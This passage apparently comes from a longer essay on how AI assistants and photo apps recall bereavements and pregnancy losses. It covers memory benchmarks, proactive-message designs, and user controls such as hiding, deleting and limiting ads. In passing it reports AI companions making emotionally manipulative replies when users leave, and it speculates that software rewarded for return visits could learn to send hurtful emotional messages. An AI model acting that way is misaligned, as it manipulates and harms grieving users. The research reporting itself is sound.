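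Gemini 3.5 Flash leaked private information in 36.6% of its answers when it had the full history, but in only 6.5% when it had a written profile. GPT-5.5's rate was about the same with either. A memory design that protects users of one model may therefore not help users of another. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Gemini treats a profile as background, whereas GPT-5.5 treats everything in it as safe to use.

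Sensitive posts seem to affect the models more than ordinary posts do. Adding 40 sensitive posts to the written profile lowered Gemini's average score on three tests of restraint by 5.5 points and GPT-5.5's by 2.5 points. Adding 40 ordinary posts changed each score by less than a point.

The events were invented, and no bereaved person read these answers. A judge checked whether the assistant had mentioned the events, not how a mention would affect a reader. PersistBench can give the same grade to an irrelevant mention of a stillbirth as to an irrelevant mention of a taste for jazz. It also can't distinguish between someone who would be upset by a kind word about her father and someone who would be glad to be reminded of him. People in the Facebook interviews had both reactions to old photographs, often in the same person, but we don't know how far this applies to a sentence generated by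 an assistant.

The tests also examine models under laboratory conditions, while companies add their own instructions and filters to their products. The underlying risk is still real, because *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) found that five commercial assistants stored health and other sensitive details about invented users and showed users only part of what they had stored.

### A pregnancy that never ends

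An assistant can also hurt someone by remembering what was true before the loss. Suppose an assistant has stored "User is pregnant, due 14 September 2026". In March, the user asks how much leave an employer has to give her after a miscarriage. She never writes that she is no longer pregnant, so the software may not update the memory. In August, she asks for help planning the autumn, and the assistant suggests keeping September free for the baby.

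Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, call this an implicit conflict, in which new information makes an old memory false without directly contradicting it. Their own example is a person who cycles to work and later mentions a broken leg. They wrote 400 such scenarios, had experts check them, and hid the two relevant conversations in histories of up to 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They then asked three kinds of question. Applied to the pregnancy, these would be:

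- a direct question, such as whether the user is still pregnant;
- a question with a false assumption, such as which maternity clothes she should buy now that she is six months along;
- an ordinary request that depends on the change, such as planning her autumn.

The best model answered only 55.2% of the questions correctly. Models often retrieved the newer information but failed to use it, and they tended to answer as if a false assumption in the question were true. They performed especially poorly when a change in one part of a person's life affected another. A miscarriage has many such effects, because the due date, parental leave and nursery plans may be stored as separate memories, each of which remains unless something removes it.

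Similarity search can make the error more likely. A question about decorating the spare room is much more similar to "User is planning a nursery" than to a question about employment leave, so the search may return the plan without the evidence that it no longer applies. A strict threshold could also drop a helpful memory that records the loss.

Newer models have not solved this. Goel and colleagues ran the same scenarios with GPT-5.6-luna, which got between 36.4% and 69.8% correct, depending on the memory system. Their scoring differed from the original, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 55.2%. The simplest system, which puts as much of the recent history as possible into the model's input, scored highest. That history gave the model more evidence that circumstances had changed, but also more private material to misuse, and the system revealed an inappropriate detail in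 69.0% of the messages in their privacy test.

In tests by Jiang and colleagues, assistants also relied on expired interests, such as planning a cruise. GPT-5.5 did so in 25.7% of cases with a written profile and in 51.4% with retrieved facts. An outdated cruise suggestion is only annoying, but the same error may lead an assistant to treat a pregnancy as ongoing after it has ended.

Even an explicit correction, which should be easier to handle, may not be enough. Goel and colleagues tested assistants after a user had asked them to change a stored fact. The assistants had to answer questions about other facts that depended on it, giving only the new answer. By this strict standard, no system succeeded in more than 3.7% of 164 cases. A user who reports a miscarriage could still receive answers that mention her old due date.

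An assistant can also infer a loss too quickly. The woman who asked about leave might have been asking for a friend, in which case a record of a miscarriage would be false. The assistant needs much less evidence to stop relying on the pregnancy memory than to store a loss in its place.

### How long ago it happened

Even an accurate memory of a loss can lead to a mistake about time. Suppose the woman writes on 12 March 2026 that she miscarried a week ago. If *c* is the date of the conversation, *d* the interval she gives and *t* today's date, then

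date of loss = *c* − *d*, and time since the loss = *t* − *c* + *d*.

If a user tells an assistant on 12 March that they miscarried a week ago, the loss was on 5 March. If the system stores only "User miscarried a week ago", without the date of the entry, the assistant may offer sympathy in December as if the loss had just happened. A system that treats the date of the entry as the date of the loss will put the anniversary on 12 March, a week late.

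Hu and colleagues also tested memory systems on questions about time, using LoCoMo, a set of long conversations. In one example, which Goel and colleagues reproduce, a woman mentions on 8 May 2023 that she went to a support group the day before, so the correct date for the visit is 7 May. With GPT-4o-mini, a system called MEMOS answered 78.5% of the questions about time correctly. Plain similarity search got 31.8%, MemU 27.8% and Mem0, another commercial system, 1.2%. A newer model would probably calculate dates better, but it couldn't recover a date that the memory system had failed to keep.

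MEMOS was much less successful at keeping memories out of answers where they didn't belong. On completely unrelated questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 42.7 out of 100 with MEMOS and 77.6 with plain similarity search. An assistant built this way would be more likely to retrieve the right anniversary, but also more likely to mention it when the user asked about something else.

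## Messages and reminders the user did not ask for

An assistant can bring up a loss without being asked, either in a conversation the user started or in a proactive message, which is a message sent without a request just before it.

A user who has opened a conversation is ready to type, and her last message gives the assistant some idea of her mood. A message she didn't ask for can reach her in a meeting or at a funeral, when the assistant has heard nothing from her for weeks. If it comes as a text, she may not be able to avoid it by staying out of the app.

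### An AI diary that brought up the past

In *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) studied unprompted recall in conversations that users had started. From November 2025 to February 2026, 40 people wrote about their lives to an AI diary called Luke and rated each session from 1 to 7. Luke ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. The researchers randomly varied how much conversation history Luke received, from a summary of earlier conversations to that summary plus every earlier message.

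More memory raised Luke's accuracy on standard memory tests from 19.7% to 70.1%, but users' ratings barely changed. Every version of Luke had at least the summary, so this doesn't show that users would be as happy if Luke had no memory.

An AI model then searched all 1,872 sessions for moments when memory came up, and people checked what it had found. They confirmed 66 unprompted recalls, such as "How was your trip to the flower shop?" Users took up the recalled topic in 19 of the 64 cases the researchers analyzed further. That count is probably too low, because the researchers included only cases where the user's next message shared a word with the topic. Someone who answered the flower-shop question with "It was lovely, thanks" would count as having ignored it.

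Some people rate everything highly, so Sumida and colleagues compared each session with the same person's other sessions:

*z* = (session rating − user's average rating) / standard deviation of the user's ratings

The AI model that had searched the sessions also judged how well each recall fitted what the user had just written:

| Fit with the conversation | Recalls | Average *z* |
|---|---|---|
| Followed naturally | 31 | −0.10 |
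| Loosely related | 25 | +0.03 |
| Mistimed | 8 | −0.48 |

Even accurate, well-timed recalls did not reliably increase satisfaction. Mistimed recalls were associated with ratings about half a standard deviation lower, or half a point for someone whose ratings typically vary by one point. In one mistimed recall, a user thanked Luke and said good night, and Luke replied with an accurate, kindly worded mention of the user's exhaustion from caring for a sick son.

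With only eight cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.17 to +0.21, so the true difference could be zero. A different AI model judged the same recalls and found only three mistimed ones. Those sessions also had low ratings, but the two judges often disagreed about timing. A bad day could also explain both the clash and the low rating. Luke opened one session by asking about "your little superhero's day", and the user, who wrote back about a serious fight with a spouse, might have given a low rating whatever the diary said.

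Users seemed to welcome memory more when they invited it, by asking whether Luke remembered something or by mentioning an earlier conversation. In 48 such sessions, ratings were 0.56 standard deviations higher when the reply showed that Luke remembered (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.98). But only 11 of the sessions had such a reply, and a second method of calculation gave an interval that included zero. When one user asked about an earlier conversation on Brittany, Luke said they had never discussed it. The same answer would presumably hurt much more if the user had asked about a conversation on a dead parent.

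Newer models will probably fail less often. Given only the summary, GPT-5.5 produced replies that showed memory in 53.4% of these moments, compared with 23.6% for Luke's model, though no user saw or rated the GPT-5.5 replies.

A firmer result is that in sessions where users often referred to the past, longer messages from them went with lower ratings. Sumida and colleagues interpret this as a sign that users disliked having to explain again something the system had lost. That is a good reason for an assistant to remember a death when the user mentions it, but a much weaker reason to raise the death unprompted.

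It is uncertain how far any of this applies to grief. The researchers paid the participants, 92.5% of whom were women. Participants had agreed to the public release of their conversations and were told to share only what they were comfortable releasing, so many painful subjects may never have come up. They also opened the sessions themselves, so the study can't show how they would have reacted to the same words in an unprompted text message.

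### How an assistant comes to write first

An assistant goes through several steps to send the first message, and a loss can disrupt each of them. Suppose a woman tells an assistant on Monday that she has a 12-week pregnancy scan on Thursday.

1. **Trigger.** Something wakes the software without a request from her. It may be a date she mentioned, a regular timer, a long silence or a new email in a connected account.
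2. **Decision.** A fixed rule or a model judges whether to send anything.
3. **Text.** The model writes the message, either in advance or when it is due.
4. **Timing.** The software chooses a moment and checks limits such as quiet hours.
5. **Record.** The software stores her reply, refusal or silence, which can affect the next decision.

*Proactive AI* (Yang, 2026) proposes a design for these steps and describes a working prototype, illustrated with an invented conversation instead of a user trial. The design mainly addresses stale messages. In Yang's example, a user mentions an interview and the assistant plans to wish them luck the next morning. If the interview is then cancelled, a simple timer would still send the message.

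Yang therefore separates two kinds of plan. A "Send" plan stores finished wording and suits delays of seconds or minutes. A "Reconsider" plan stores only a future time to decide, and suits anything hours or days away. With either plan, the software has to check the latest conversation before sending anything, then confirm, change or cancel the plan. If the woman writes on Wednesday that she has miscarried, the assistant can cancel its question about the scan.

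Someone who has just miscarried, though, has little reason to tell an assistant. If she doesn't, the check finds nothing new since Monday's conversation, and on Friday she may receive a cheerful question about the scan even though the software worked as designed. The check can prevent only the mistakes that the assistant has enough information to detect.

Yang's design also includes an optional limit on silence, so that the assistant cannot keep deciding to say nothing. If *t* is the current time and *b* the deadline for the next contact, the assistant must write when

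enabled ∧ (*t* ≥ *b*) ∧ allow(*t*),

where ∧ means "and". The user chooses whether to enable the rule, and allow(*t*) covers outside limits such as quiet hours and a maximum number of messages. When all three conditions hold, the model can still choose what to say, but it can no longer choose to stay silent.

Suppose the deadline is 21 days after the assistant's last message and falls on the anniversary of the user's father's death. The rule then requires the assistant to contact the user that day. A developer could add the anniversary to the outside limits, but only if the system had stored both the date and the user's wish to be left alone. Users who would like a message that day would need the opposite setting.

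### Reasons to write, and what becomes of a "no"

Feng, Xiao and Shen read the code and model instructions of 12 open-source projects to examine how existing software makes these choices (*A Life of Its Own*, November 2026). They mainly compared four companions, presented as a friend or partner, with four assistants meant for tasks. They did not run the software, so their findings describe how its developers set it up, and users may see something different.

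The assistants generally needed a useful reason to write, while the companions could write with no task at all because the relationship itself counted as a reason. Feng and colleagues argue that this changes how it feels to decline a message. A person can dismiss an unwanted reminder as unhelpful, but a "thinking of you" message isn't meant to be helpful, and turning it down may feel like rebuffing someone.

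These four systems differ both in what justifies a message and in what follows a refusal:

| System | Reason to write | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Miru (companion) | A long silence or an unanswered message | The user's response goes into notes about the relationship |
| N.E.K.O (companion) | An invitation to play a small game | The next invitation comes later |
| GAIA (assistant) | A reminder or tracked task | An instruction tells the model not to repeat the offer |
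| Leon (assistant) | Something in its memory or the current context | Similar suggestions become rarer, if a model judges the reply to be a refusal |

If a woman answered a message about her late father with "not today", Leon's model would have to decide whether she was refusing the subject, the day or messages in general. Feng and colleagues make the same point about "maybe later", which a model could misread in either direction. GAIA would hold back only as long as its model followed the instruction to do so. Miru could store her answer in a note that affects how the companion treats her long afterwards, and the researchers found no code that would show her the note.

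Miru's instructions also tell the model that silence may signal restraint and that a long absence may signal coldness. A grieving person may stop opening apps for reasons unrelated to the companion. If a rule treats silence as a reason to send a greeting, her withdrawal could bring more messages.

Quiet hours are more dependable when ordinary code enforces them. Sentient, another of the assistants, holds notifications during quiet hours regardless of its model's output, and N.E.K.O's code pauses contact after the user says goodbye. An add-on called dylan-heartbeat instead relies on the model. It prompts the model after a period of silence, and the model must output a specific marker to avoid sending a message. The software pushes almost any other output to the user's phone without review.

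Feng and colleagues recommend storing a user's refusals as fixed rules and sending a message only when the model outputs an explicit decision to send one. Both changes would help someone who has said she doesn't want to hear about a death. Quiet hours would help her less, because they block messages overnight but would still allow one at noon on the anniversary.

The study could not cover companions with private code, which include most commercial ones, so it shows the range of choices developers have but not how often companies make each one.

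### ChatGPT's Pulse and dots

OpenAI launched Pulse, a daily set of suggestions in ChatGPT, in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, the system did research overnight using past chats, stored memories and feedback, then showed the results as cards in the morning. It worked only with memory switched on. Users could also let it read their Gmail and Google Calendar, but this access was off by default. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) pointed out that not everyone would want a chatbot that was proactive or drew on past chats.

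OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* warned that users might get tips for a project they had already completed. For example, a user could get tips for preparing a nursery after a stillbirth.

OpenAI's help page says every topic in Pulse went through safety checks for harmful content that violated its policies, but the page doesn't mention grief or sensitive dates. A card with ideas for a baby's room could hurt someone who had lost a baby, even though it would break no obvious policy.

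In 2024, OpenAI described limits on storing health details, which also appear in another of its help pages, *Your Year with ChatGPT*. These limits could keep a miscarriage out of the stored memories. But Pulse also used past chats, and it is unclear whether the limits applied to them. The limits could even backfire, because ChatGPT might leave out the miscarriage as a health detail but keep "User is planning a nursery" as a home project.

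In June 2026, OpenAI began replacing Pulse with scheduled tasks, as Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026) reports. The company said it had learned that proactive features were most useful when they were "personalized, action-oriented, and steerable by the user". Users can still ask for a daily briefing. They then expect the message, which matters for painful reminders, but ChatGPT still chooses what goes in it. OpenAI's suggested briefing draws on past chats and on emails about things like appointments, so after a loss it could include a clinic's automatic message about a scan.

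OpenAI went further on 29 September 2026, when it launched dots, personal agents that keep working between conversations (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). From 28 October, some US subscribers could also exchange texts with their dot, which would write to them "proactively with updates that may be relevant for you". The entries on dots contain nothing about bereavement or other sensitive subjects.

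Texting uses the same memory as the app, so something a user typed in private could affect a message that appears on their lock screen, where a colleague could see it.

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced on 2 December that subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan could also have dots, which it described as finding "ways to help before you ask". In one of its examples, a dot detects that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's policy and offers to request a refund. This would save people money, but a dot that did the same for a pram could write to a woman whose baby had died since she bought it. The message could ruin her day even if the price was correct and she might want the refund.

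ChatGPT's summary of what it remembers can include the option "Don't mention this again", which OpenAI says reduces future references to the information. Some references may still appear, and even one more message about a loss may upset someone who is grieving.

### Whether return visits favor emotional messages

A company that sends unprompted messages needs a way to tell which ones work. It can easily count replies and return visits, but it usually has no record of distress. If its software learns from those counts alone, it could come to favor messages that people find hard to ignore.

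Suppose an assistant can send one of two messages. The first says that a library book is due. It brings 10% of recipients back to the app and upsets nobody. The second mentions the anniversary of a mother's death. It brings back 40% but upsets 20%. If *R* is the share who return, *H* the share who are hurt, and *λ* the weight the company gives to hurting someone, each message has the score

score = *R* − *λH*.

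The library message scores 0.10 and the anniversary message scores 0.40 − 0.20*λ*. The anniversary message scores higher only if *λ* is below 1.5, which means the company considers hurting one person less bad than losing one and a half return visits. A company that doesn't measure hurt has in effect set *λ* to zero.

The numbers are invented, and the evidence that real systems behave like this is indirect. Sumida and colleagues found that users were about as likely to take up a mistimed topic as a well-timed one. If that holds elsewhere, users' replies would give software little information about when not to raise a topic. Facebook had a similar problem when it counted shares as approval, because people also shared painful memories.

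Feng and colleagues suggest that an AI companion that gives a user's absence emotional meaning could make leaving feel consequential, though they did not test this in the systems they examined. They cite work by De Freitas and colleagues on companions' emotionally manipulative replies when users try to leave. A reply to a goodbye differs from a message sent weeks later, but both can make someone feel responsible for a companion's feelings.

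Commercial pressure can't fully explain why companions send unprompted messages. Miru and dylan-heartbeat are open-source projects, and both may message a user who has gone silent. Some developers evidently want a companion to seem attached to its user, whether or not they earn anything from the next visit. A company that earns money from visits would have an additional reason to keep such a design.

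In August 2025, OpenAI said it judged ChatGPT's success by whether people left after finishing what they came for, not by time spent, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT* (2025). That standard is sensible for a conversation the user starts, but harder to apply to a proactive message, because the user didn't come for anything. When OpenAI retired Pulse, it cited "strong engagement" with tasks as a sign that people valued them. They may well have, but engagement doesn't show whether a message was welcome or painful.

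Software rewarded for return visits could therefore plausibly learn to favor emotional messages, including messages about losses, but none of this evidence shows that any company's software has done so. To test this fairly, researchers would need to randomly vary what the software is rewarded for, then ask recipients whether they had wanted its messages. They would also need to reach the people who never replied, because these may include those the messages hurt most.

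### Messages people have asked for

Some users want an assistant to message them first. In *Feature request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user asks for ChatGPT to send reminders about packing and flights, and to follow up on goals and long-running projects. The user is enthusiastic about these messages but also wants quiet hours, a choice of topics and a way to turn the messages off completely. One post can't show how common these wishes are.

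A user who asks for a reminder supplies the date and the reason, so the software doesn't have to infer a loss from her searches or her silence. She can also say what the message is for. Someone planning to mark a due date with a plant, as Tina Nandha's family did, might want a reminder to order it. Another person might ask for a prompt to call their sister on the anniversary of their mother's death. That prompt would bring two people together, and much of the comfort in the Facebook interviews came from such contact.

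People whose friends have stopped mentioning a death may benefit most from a message they did not ask for. They may want the day acknowledged, even if they know the message comes from software.

Users who have given a general permission may welcome even an unexpected message. Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions. One had set hers to wake on a schedule and use the web. She had once mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a particular school, and after a scheduled wake-up the companion looked at the school's website. "I was really moved when I saw it," she said. She knew that a program had woken the companion, but this didn't spoil the experience because she felt that the companion had chosen what to do next.

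She regarded the companion as a partner, had given it the freedom to act, and was remembering a missed school rather than a death. Someone who had just left a default setting on might find the same search unsettling. But her reaction suggests that not every reminder of an old regret is an intrusion.

A request can also go out of date. In the diary study, users who invited a memory did so in the message just before Luke's reply, but a woman who asks in March for a reminder the following March may feel differently by the time it arrives. Yang's "Reconsider" plan suits this case because the software would check for newer information before writing, and could cancel the reminder if she had said in February that she couldn't face the day that year. If she had said nothing, her request would still be better evidence of what she wanted than a model's inference from her silence.

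## What users can hide, switch off or delete

People can also tell a system in advance what they don't want to see. Photo apps let users hide a person or a day, Google and Facebook let them limit baby advertisements, and ChatGPT lets them delete things it has stored. As of late 2026, none of these protections is on by default, and each has gaps:

| Control | What it acts on | What it leaves untouched |
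|---|---|---|
| Facebook: hide a person or date | Memories | Other people's posts in the feed |
| Google Photos: hide a face or date | Featured memories at the top of the app | Moments, a separate timeline |
| Apple Photos: feature a person, place or day less | Memories, featured photos and the Photos widget | Some pictures, unless the user chooses "Never" for a person |
| Google: limit pregnancy and parenting ads | Search, YouTube and Discover, while signed in | Other companies' services, and ads prompted by a search |
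| Facebook: see less of parenting ads | Ads on Facebook | Some parenting ads |
| ChatGPT: delete a saved memory | That stored fact | The original chat, files and connected apps |
| ChatGPT: temporary chat | New memories, which it doesn't create | Existing memories, which it can still use |

### Hiding a person or a day

Facebook users can list names and dates to keep out of Memories, according to a guide by AARP, an American organization for older people. Facebook does not notify the people on the list. The phone app can also hide keywords, so a woman could keep out posts that mention her baby's name, but the website doesn't offer this. The guide says choosing "None" in a separate notification setting stops Memories altogether, but a reporter at The Next Web (2020) still saw Memories in the feed occasionally after turning notifications off.

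Hiding a date in Google Photos removes pictures taken on that date from the featured memories. If a man hides 12 March 2024, the day his father died, the app can still show him a picture of his father from 12 March 2019 when 12 March 2027 comes. Neither Google nor Apple lists a setting that turns off memories on the anniversary itself.

Facebook's date filter had the same limit when *Not On This Day* (Meyer, 2016) gave a nine-step guide to using it. Meyer wished that users could block a date in every year at once, such as an ex-spouse's birthday. If the man in the example had posted on Facebook since January 2009, he would have had to enter 12 March separately for each of the 16 years up to his father's death. Meyer found that the easiest way to switch off On This Day was to hide every date from 1900 to 2099.

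Google lets users hide a person at two levels. "Show less" still allows group photos that include the person, while "Blocked" hides those too. Blocking a face also removes it from the "People & pets" page, according to Google's *Set up & manage your face groups*. Someone who blocks her mother to avoid surprises therefore loses the page that gathers her mother's pictures until she reverses the block.

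Apple's *Feature a person, a place, or memory less often in Photos* explains that iPhone users can hide a person starting from any photo of them. To see less of a day or place, they have to start from a memory the app has already made, so they may come across the painful pictures while trying to avoid them. Apple's older *iPod touch User Guide* describes a switch that turns off all memories of holidays in the user's country, which might help around Mother's Day if Apple counts it as a holiday.

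Apple's controls are also hard to reverse. The older guide says that users who want to see a hidden person again have to reset the memory settings, and Gizmodo's *How to Block Someone From Appearing in Your iPhone Photo Memories* (2023) found unblocking more difficult than in Google Photos. Apple's current instructions still list only general resets. If a woman had hidden her ex-husband and her late father, and then felt ready to see photos of her father, the reset would probably unhide both men and she would have to hide her ex-husband again.

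### Limiting baby advertisements

Google lets users limit advertisements on five sensitive topics, one of which is pregnancy and parenting. It allows all five by default and warns that searches can still bring up advertisements on a limited topic. A woman who searches for help after a miscarriage could therefore see pregnancy advertisements even with the limit on.

Facebook has a similar control called "See less". Its help page says users "won't get as many ads about that topic" but may still see some. In 2021, the choice did not carry over to Instagram, according to Facebook's *What are my ad preferences and how can I adjust them*.

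Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, tested whether "See less" works. They recruited 201 Facebook users and assigned 110, all living with a child under ten, to the topic of parenting, and the others, who had dieted in the past, to weight control. Participants shared the advertisements they saw in three rounds, about a week apart. In the second round, a randomly chosen group, including 46 from the parenting group, marked "See less" for their topic. The rest changed nothing.

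The control did not significantly reduce advertisements on either topic. It was also less effective for some users whose age and gender matched the topic (for parenting, women aged 25 to 45).

Castleman and Korolova suspect that the control was built for an older kind of advertising. Advertisers used to choose an interest such as parenting, and "See less" stopped them from using it to target a user. Meta's newer software can find likely customers from their browsing, purchases and the behavior of similar users, without the advertiser naming any interest. A woman could therefore still see a pram advertisement even if Facebook kept its promise to stop advertisers from targeting her by that interest. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

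None of the participants was recruited because of a bereavement. Parents of small children still have reasons to look at baby products, and the researchers also sent the 62 parents who had seen no parenting advertisements to baby companies' websites. "See less" might work better for someone who has stopped shopping for a baby. The study was short, and 46 people may be too few to detect a modest reduction. Still, the result fits the experience of Gillian Brockell and Hayley Dawe, who both kept seeing baby advertisements after telling Facebook they didn't want them.

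### What deletion removes from an assistant

Suppose a woman mentioned her miscarriage to ChatGPT while asking about sick leave, and ChatGPT saved it as a memory. She also uploaded a letter from the hospital and connected her email account. If she deletes the conversation, the saved memory may remain, according to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ*. To remove the information, she has to delete both, then check for it in:

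- the summary that ChatGPT keeps about her;
- her other chats, including archived ones;
- the files in her library, such as the hospital letter;
- connected apps, such as her email.

Disconnecting her email stops ChatGPT from reading the clinic's messages in her inbox, but doesn't delete them. Deletions may not take effect immediately, so ChatGPT could mention the miscarriage soon afterwards even if she has deleted every reference to it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging.

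AI Toolbox's *How to Manage ChatGPT Memory* (2026) points out that the summary doesn't necessarily include everything ChatGPT can draw on, so she can't rely on it to know whether she has finished. ChatGPT can show the sources behind a personalized reply, which would help her trace a memory she had missed, but only after ChatGPT had used it. The five assistants that Jarin and colleagues tested had a similar gap. Other assistants store memories differently, so the steps that work for ChatGPT may not be enough elsewhere.

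Deleting only some of the memories can make things worse. After a miscarriage, a user may start by deleting the entry that hurts most, "User miscarried in March", and overlook "User is pregnant, due 14 September". ChatGPT might then treat the pregnancy as ongoing, because the entry about the miscarriage would be gone. It is safer to delete the entries about the pregnancy, the due date and the plans for the baby first.

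Users can also stop ChatGPT from drawing on memories without deleting each one. It has separate settings for saved memories and past chats, and OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* says users can turn off both. OpenAI says ChatGPT's yearly recap needs both settings on, so turning off either would prevent the recap. Some people who were bereaved during the year might want to do that before December.

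A temporary chat never creates memories, but AI Toolbox reports that it can use existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before the first message. A woman who opened a temporary chat to avoid the subject of her loss could still see it mentioned.

### Former partners who kept appearing

The best evidence on why hiding one person may not be enough comes from breakups. In *Am I Never Going to Be Free of All This Crap?*, Pinter, Jiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed 19 adults in the United States who had unexpectedly come across upsetting content about a former partner on Facebook six days to five years after the breakup. Ten described seeing old posts in On This Day, and six had seen something in their news feeds. Eleven had come across an ex in a space they still shared, such as a group, an event page or the comments under a mutual friend's picture.

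Some of these encounters happened after one partner had unfriended or blocked the other. One man's ex-boyfriend had unfriended him, but he still saw the ex's comment on a friend's photo. A woman had blocked her ex-husband, his family and their mutual friends, but Facebook still suggested that she befriend relatives of his new girlfriend's wife at the time.

Deleting pictures didn't always work either. One man removed everything he could find on his timeline about a past relationship, but On This Day then showed him things that had never been there. Another participant hid or deleted her own photos of an ex, but her family's pages still had some. She untagged herself from those, and her relatives wanted to know why she was angry with them.

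Pinter and colleagues use the term "social periphery" for the in-laws, mutual friends, groups and events that entered someone's life through a relationship and remain online after it ends. Facebook's breakup controls apply only between the two former partners' accounts, so they don't cover these other connections. In an interview with The Conversation, Pinter described someone who was upset by a resurfaced beach vacation photo even though their ex wasn't in it. A filter based on faces or tags would not have removed that photo.

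Most of the 19 had not tried the strongest controls. Only four used Facebook's options to unfriend or block people, and seven were still Facebook friends with their exes. Some hoped for a friendship later, and one said that unfriending "kind of makes things permanent". Unfriending can also be awkward to undo, because platforms often alert the other person when someone restores a connection.

One man, divorced after 13 years, learned during his interview that he could keep his ex-wife out of On This Day. He thought he probably wanted to, but he asked, "What else am I losing?" and hesitated because some of the memories were good.

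The researchers looked for people who had been upset, so the study can't show how often blocking fails. The woman who had blocked her ex-husband did find it effective for avoiding contact with him. But the study shows that a control can work as described and still leave much of the upsetting content in place.

### Applying the finding to a death or a lost pregnancy

Pinter and colleagues suggest that their findings could also help designers deal with other painful events, such as a death, but they interviewed people only about breakups.

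A dead person also has a periphery of connected people, places and things. If a man hides his father's face in a photo app, the app can still show him his father's boat, the dog they walked together or the garden of the hospice. A cousin's birthday tribute can still appear in his Facebook feed, because hiding someone from Memories doesn't affect what other people post. But he may want to see them. The people in the breakup study mostly wanted fewer traces of the relationship, whereas many mourners value stories and pictures from people who knew the dead person. A filter that removed the whole periphery could cut mourners off from those people.

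These controls work even less well after a lost pregnancy, because the baby had no account or tag and perhaps no face that the software could recognize. A photo of a woman five months pregnant shows only her, so she could hide it by face only by hiding herself. She could instead hide all the dates in those five months, but that would also hide photos of events such as her sister's wedding or her older child's first day at school.

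Posts about other people's babies can also remind a user of a loss. A woman who joined an online group for parents due in September, then lost her baby, may later see members post about first steps and first birthdays at about the time her own child would have reached them. If she left the group, she would stop seeing most of those posts, but she might also lose friends who had supported her after the loss.

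Keywords such as a baby's name or "scan" could help find posts that have no face in them, but not photos without captions. After a pregnancy loss, hiding pictures one at a time may often be the only precise method, and it requires the user to look at each one.

### Blocking a memory for a time

Most of these controls let users either keep a memory in use or remove it, but some people want to put a painful subject away and come back to it later. *Customizing Emotional Support* (Zheng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of wish among 22 people in mainland China who were lonely and under emotional strain. They spent seven to ten days building and talking to their own chatbots, then described and sketched what an ideal one would do.

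Six people wanted to remove conversations with negative content so that it would not come up again. One said that after venting, she wouldn't want the chatbot to raise similar topics in their next conversation. She thought users should decide whether the chatbot could draw on the earlier conversation.

Another six wanted the chatbot to keep everything. One argued that a companion should preserve the hard times too, because real relationships can't consist only of good moments. The six also included a man who was still attached to a past relationship. He had built a chatbot to play his ex-partner and told it regrets he had never expressed.

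One participant, a 21-year-old student, wanted a setting that "doesn't completely delete" certain memories but blocks them until the user reactivates them, because what people can face changes over time. This would let a bereaved person avoid an irreversible choice in the first weeks. In April, a widow could block memories about her husband's illness, then restore them in October when she wanted to write about it, without telling the whole story again.

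If a block on a subject ended automatically after six months, the subject could come up again on a bad day, so it would be better for the block to last until the user lifts it. The block would also have to cover related memories. An assistant that had blocked a miscarriage but not the pregnancy could make the same mistake as one that had deleted only the miscarriage.

Zheng and colleagues suggest letting users set rules by topic or keyword, and choose between permanent removal and a temporary block. They also suggest prompting people to reconsider before deleting a painful memory, because the memory might later help them cope. That seems risky after a bereavement, because someone who has just decided to delete a conversation about her baby's death would have to defend the decision to software. A simple way to restore the memory would protect her from regret without questioning her.

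These ideas came from a design exercise, and nobody tested them. The participants were mostly in their twenties. The researchers did not recruit them because of a bereavement, and excluded people with severe mental health conditions. Temporary blocking is promising, but whether it would help grieving people is unknown.

Facebook has offered a similar feature for breakups, Take a Break, which lets people see less of an ex for a set period without unfriending them. The divorced man in the study by Pinter and colleagues didn't know it existed until his interviewer mentioned it.

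### The work of using controls

A woman who uses all of these products might have to make ten changes after losing a pregnancy. She could hide dates in Facebook, Google Photos and Apple Photos, and limit advertisements on Google, Facebook and perhaps Instagram. In ChatGPT, she could delete a memory, a chat and a file, and disconnect her email. None of this would stop messages from baby shops or pregnancy apps.

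Many of the people Pinter and colleagues interviewed went to their settings just after seeing upsetting content, and tried to understand unclear options while still shaken. Some blamed themselves when the content came back. One woman who considered herself good with technology said the encounter "felt like a failure on my part". Pinter and colleagues worry that such people may not trust a better control if Facebook ever offers one.

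Little evidence shows how many people find these settings. When Google extended its limits to pregnancy advertisements, Search Engine Land noted in *Google lets users limit three more types of ads on YouTube, GDN* that people would have to know about the option and take the time to use it. It also asked Google for usage figures. The four people out of 19 who unfriended or blocked an ex are too few to generalize from, and some of the others knew about those options but didn't want to use them.

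People usually answer complaints about this burden by saying that only the person affected knows what hurts. The evidence on photographs and conversations supports that. In the Facebook interviews, some people looked for the dead on an anniversary and others stayed away. The lonely chatbot users split evenly between wanting to remove painful conversations and wanting to keep them. A company that made this choice for everyone would get it wrong for many people.

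A company can leave the choice to users and still do most of the work. Meyer suggested that when someone dismisses a memory, Facebook should offer to exclude the date as well. Google Photos now lets people hide a date or a face while they are looking at a memory, so they don't have to search through the settings. But by then they have already seen the picture. A setting that people can change beforehand might spare them that, but they have to know about it and think of it while they are grieving. Apps need both kinds of control, and the advance setting would be much more useful if people could mark a date once and have it apply every year.

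The reply is much weaker for baby advertisements, because so few bereaved parents want them. Those who do could change a setting so that the rest don't have to.

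## Permission to keep, to use and to mention

Most controls that companies offer take effect after the system has stored information about a loss. An assistant could instead ask permission first, but a user's "yes" can mean several things. In Guo and colleagues' account, an assistant needs separate permission to keep a fact, to use it in a given situation and to mention it openly. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* similarly recommends giving users control over "what is remembered, when it is used, and how it shapes responses".

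### One stillbirth, three permissions

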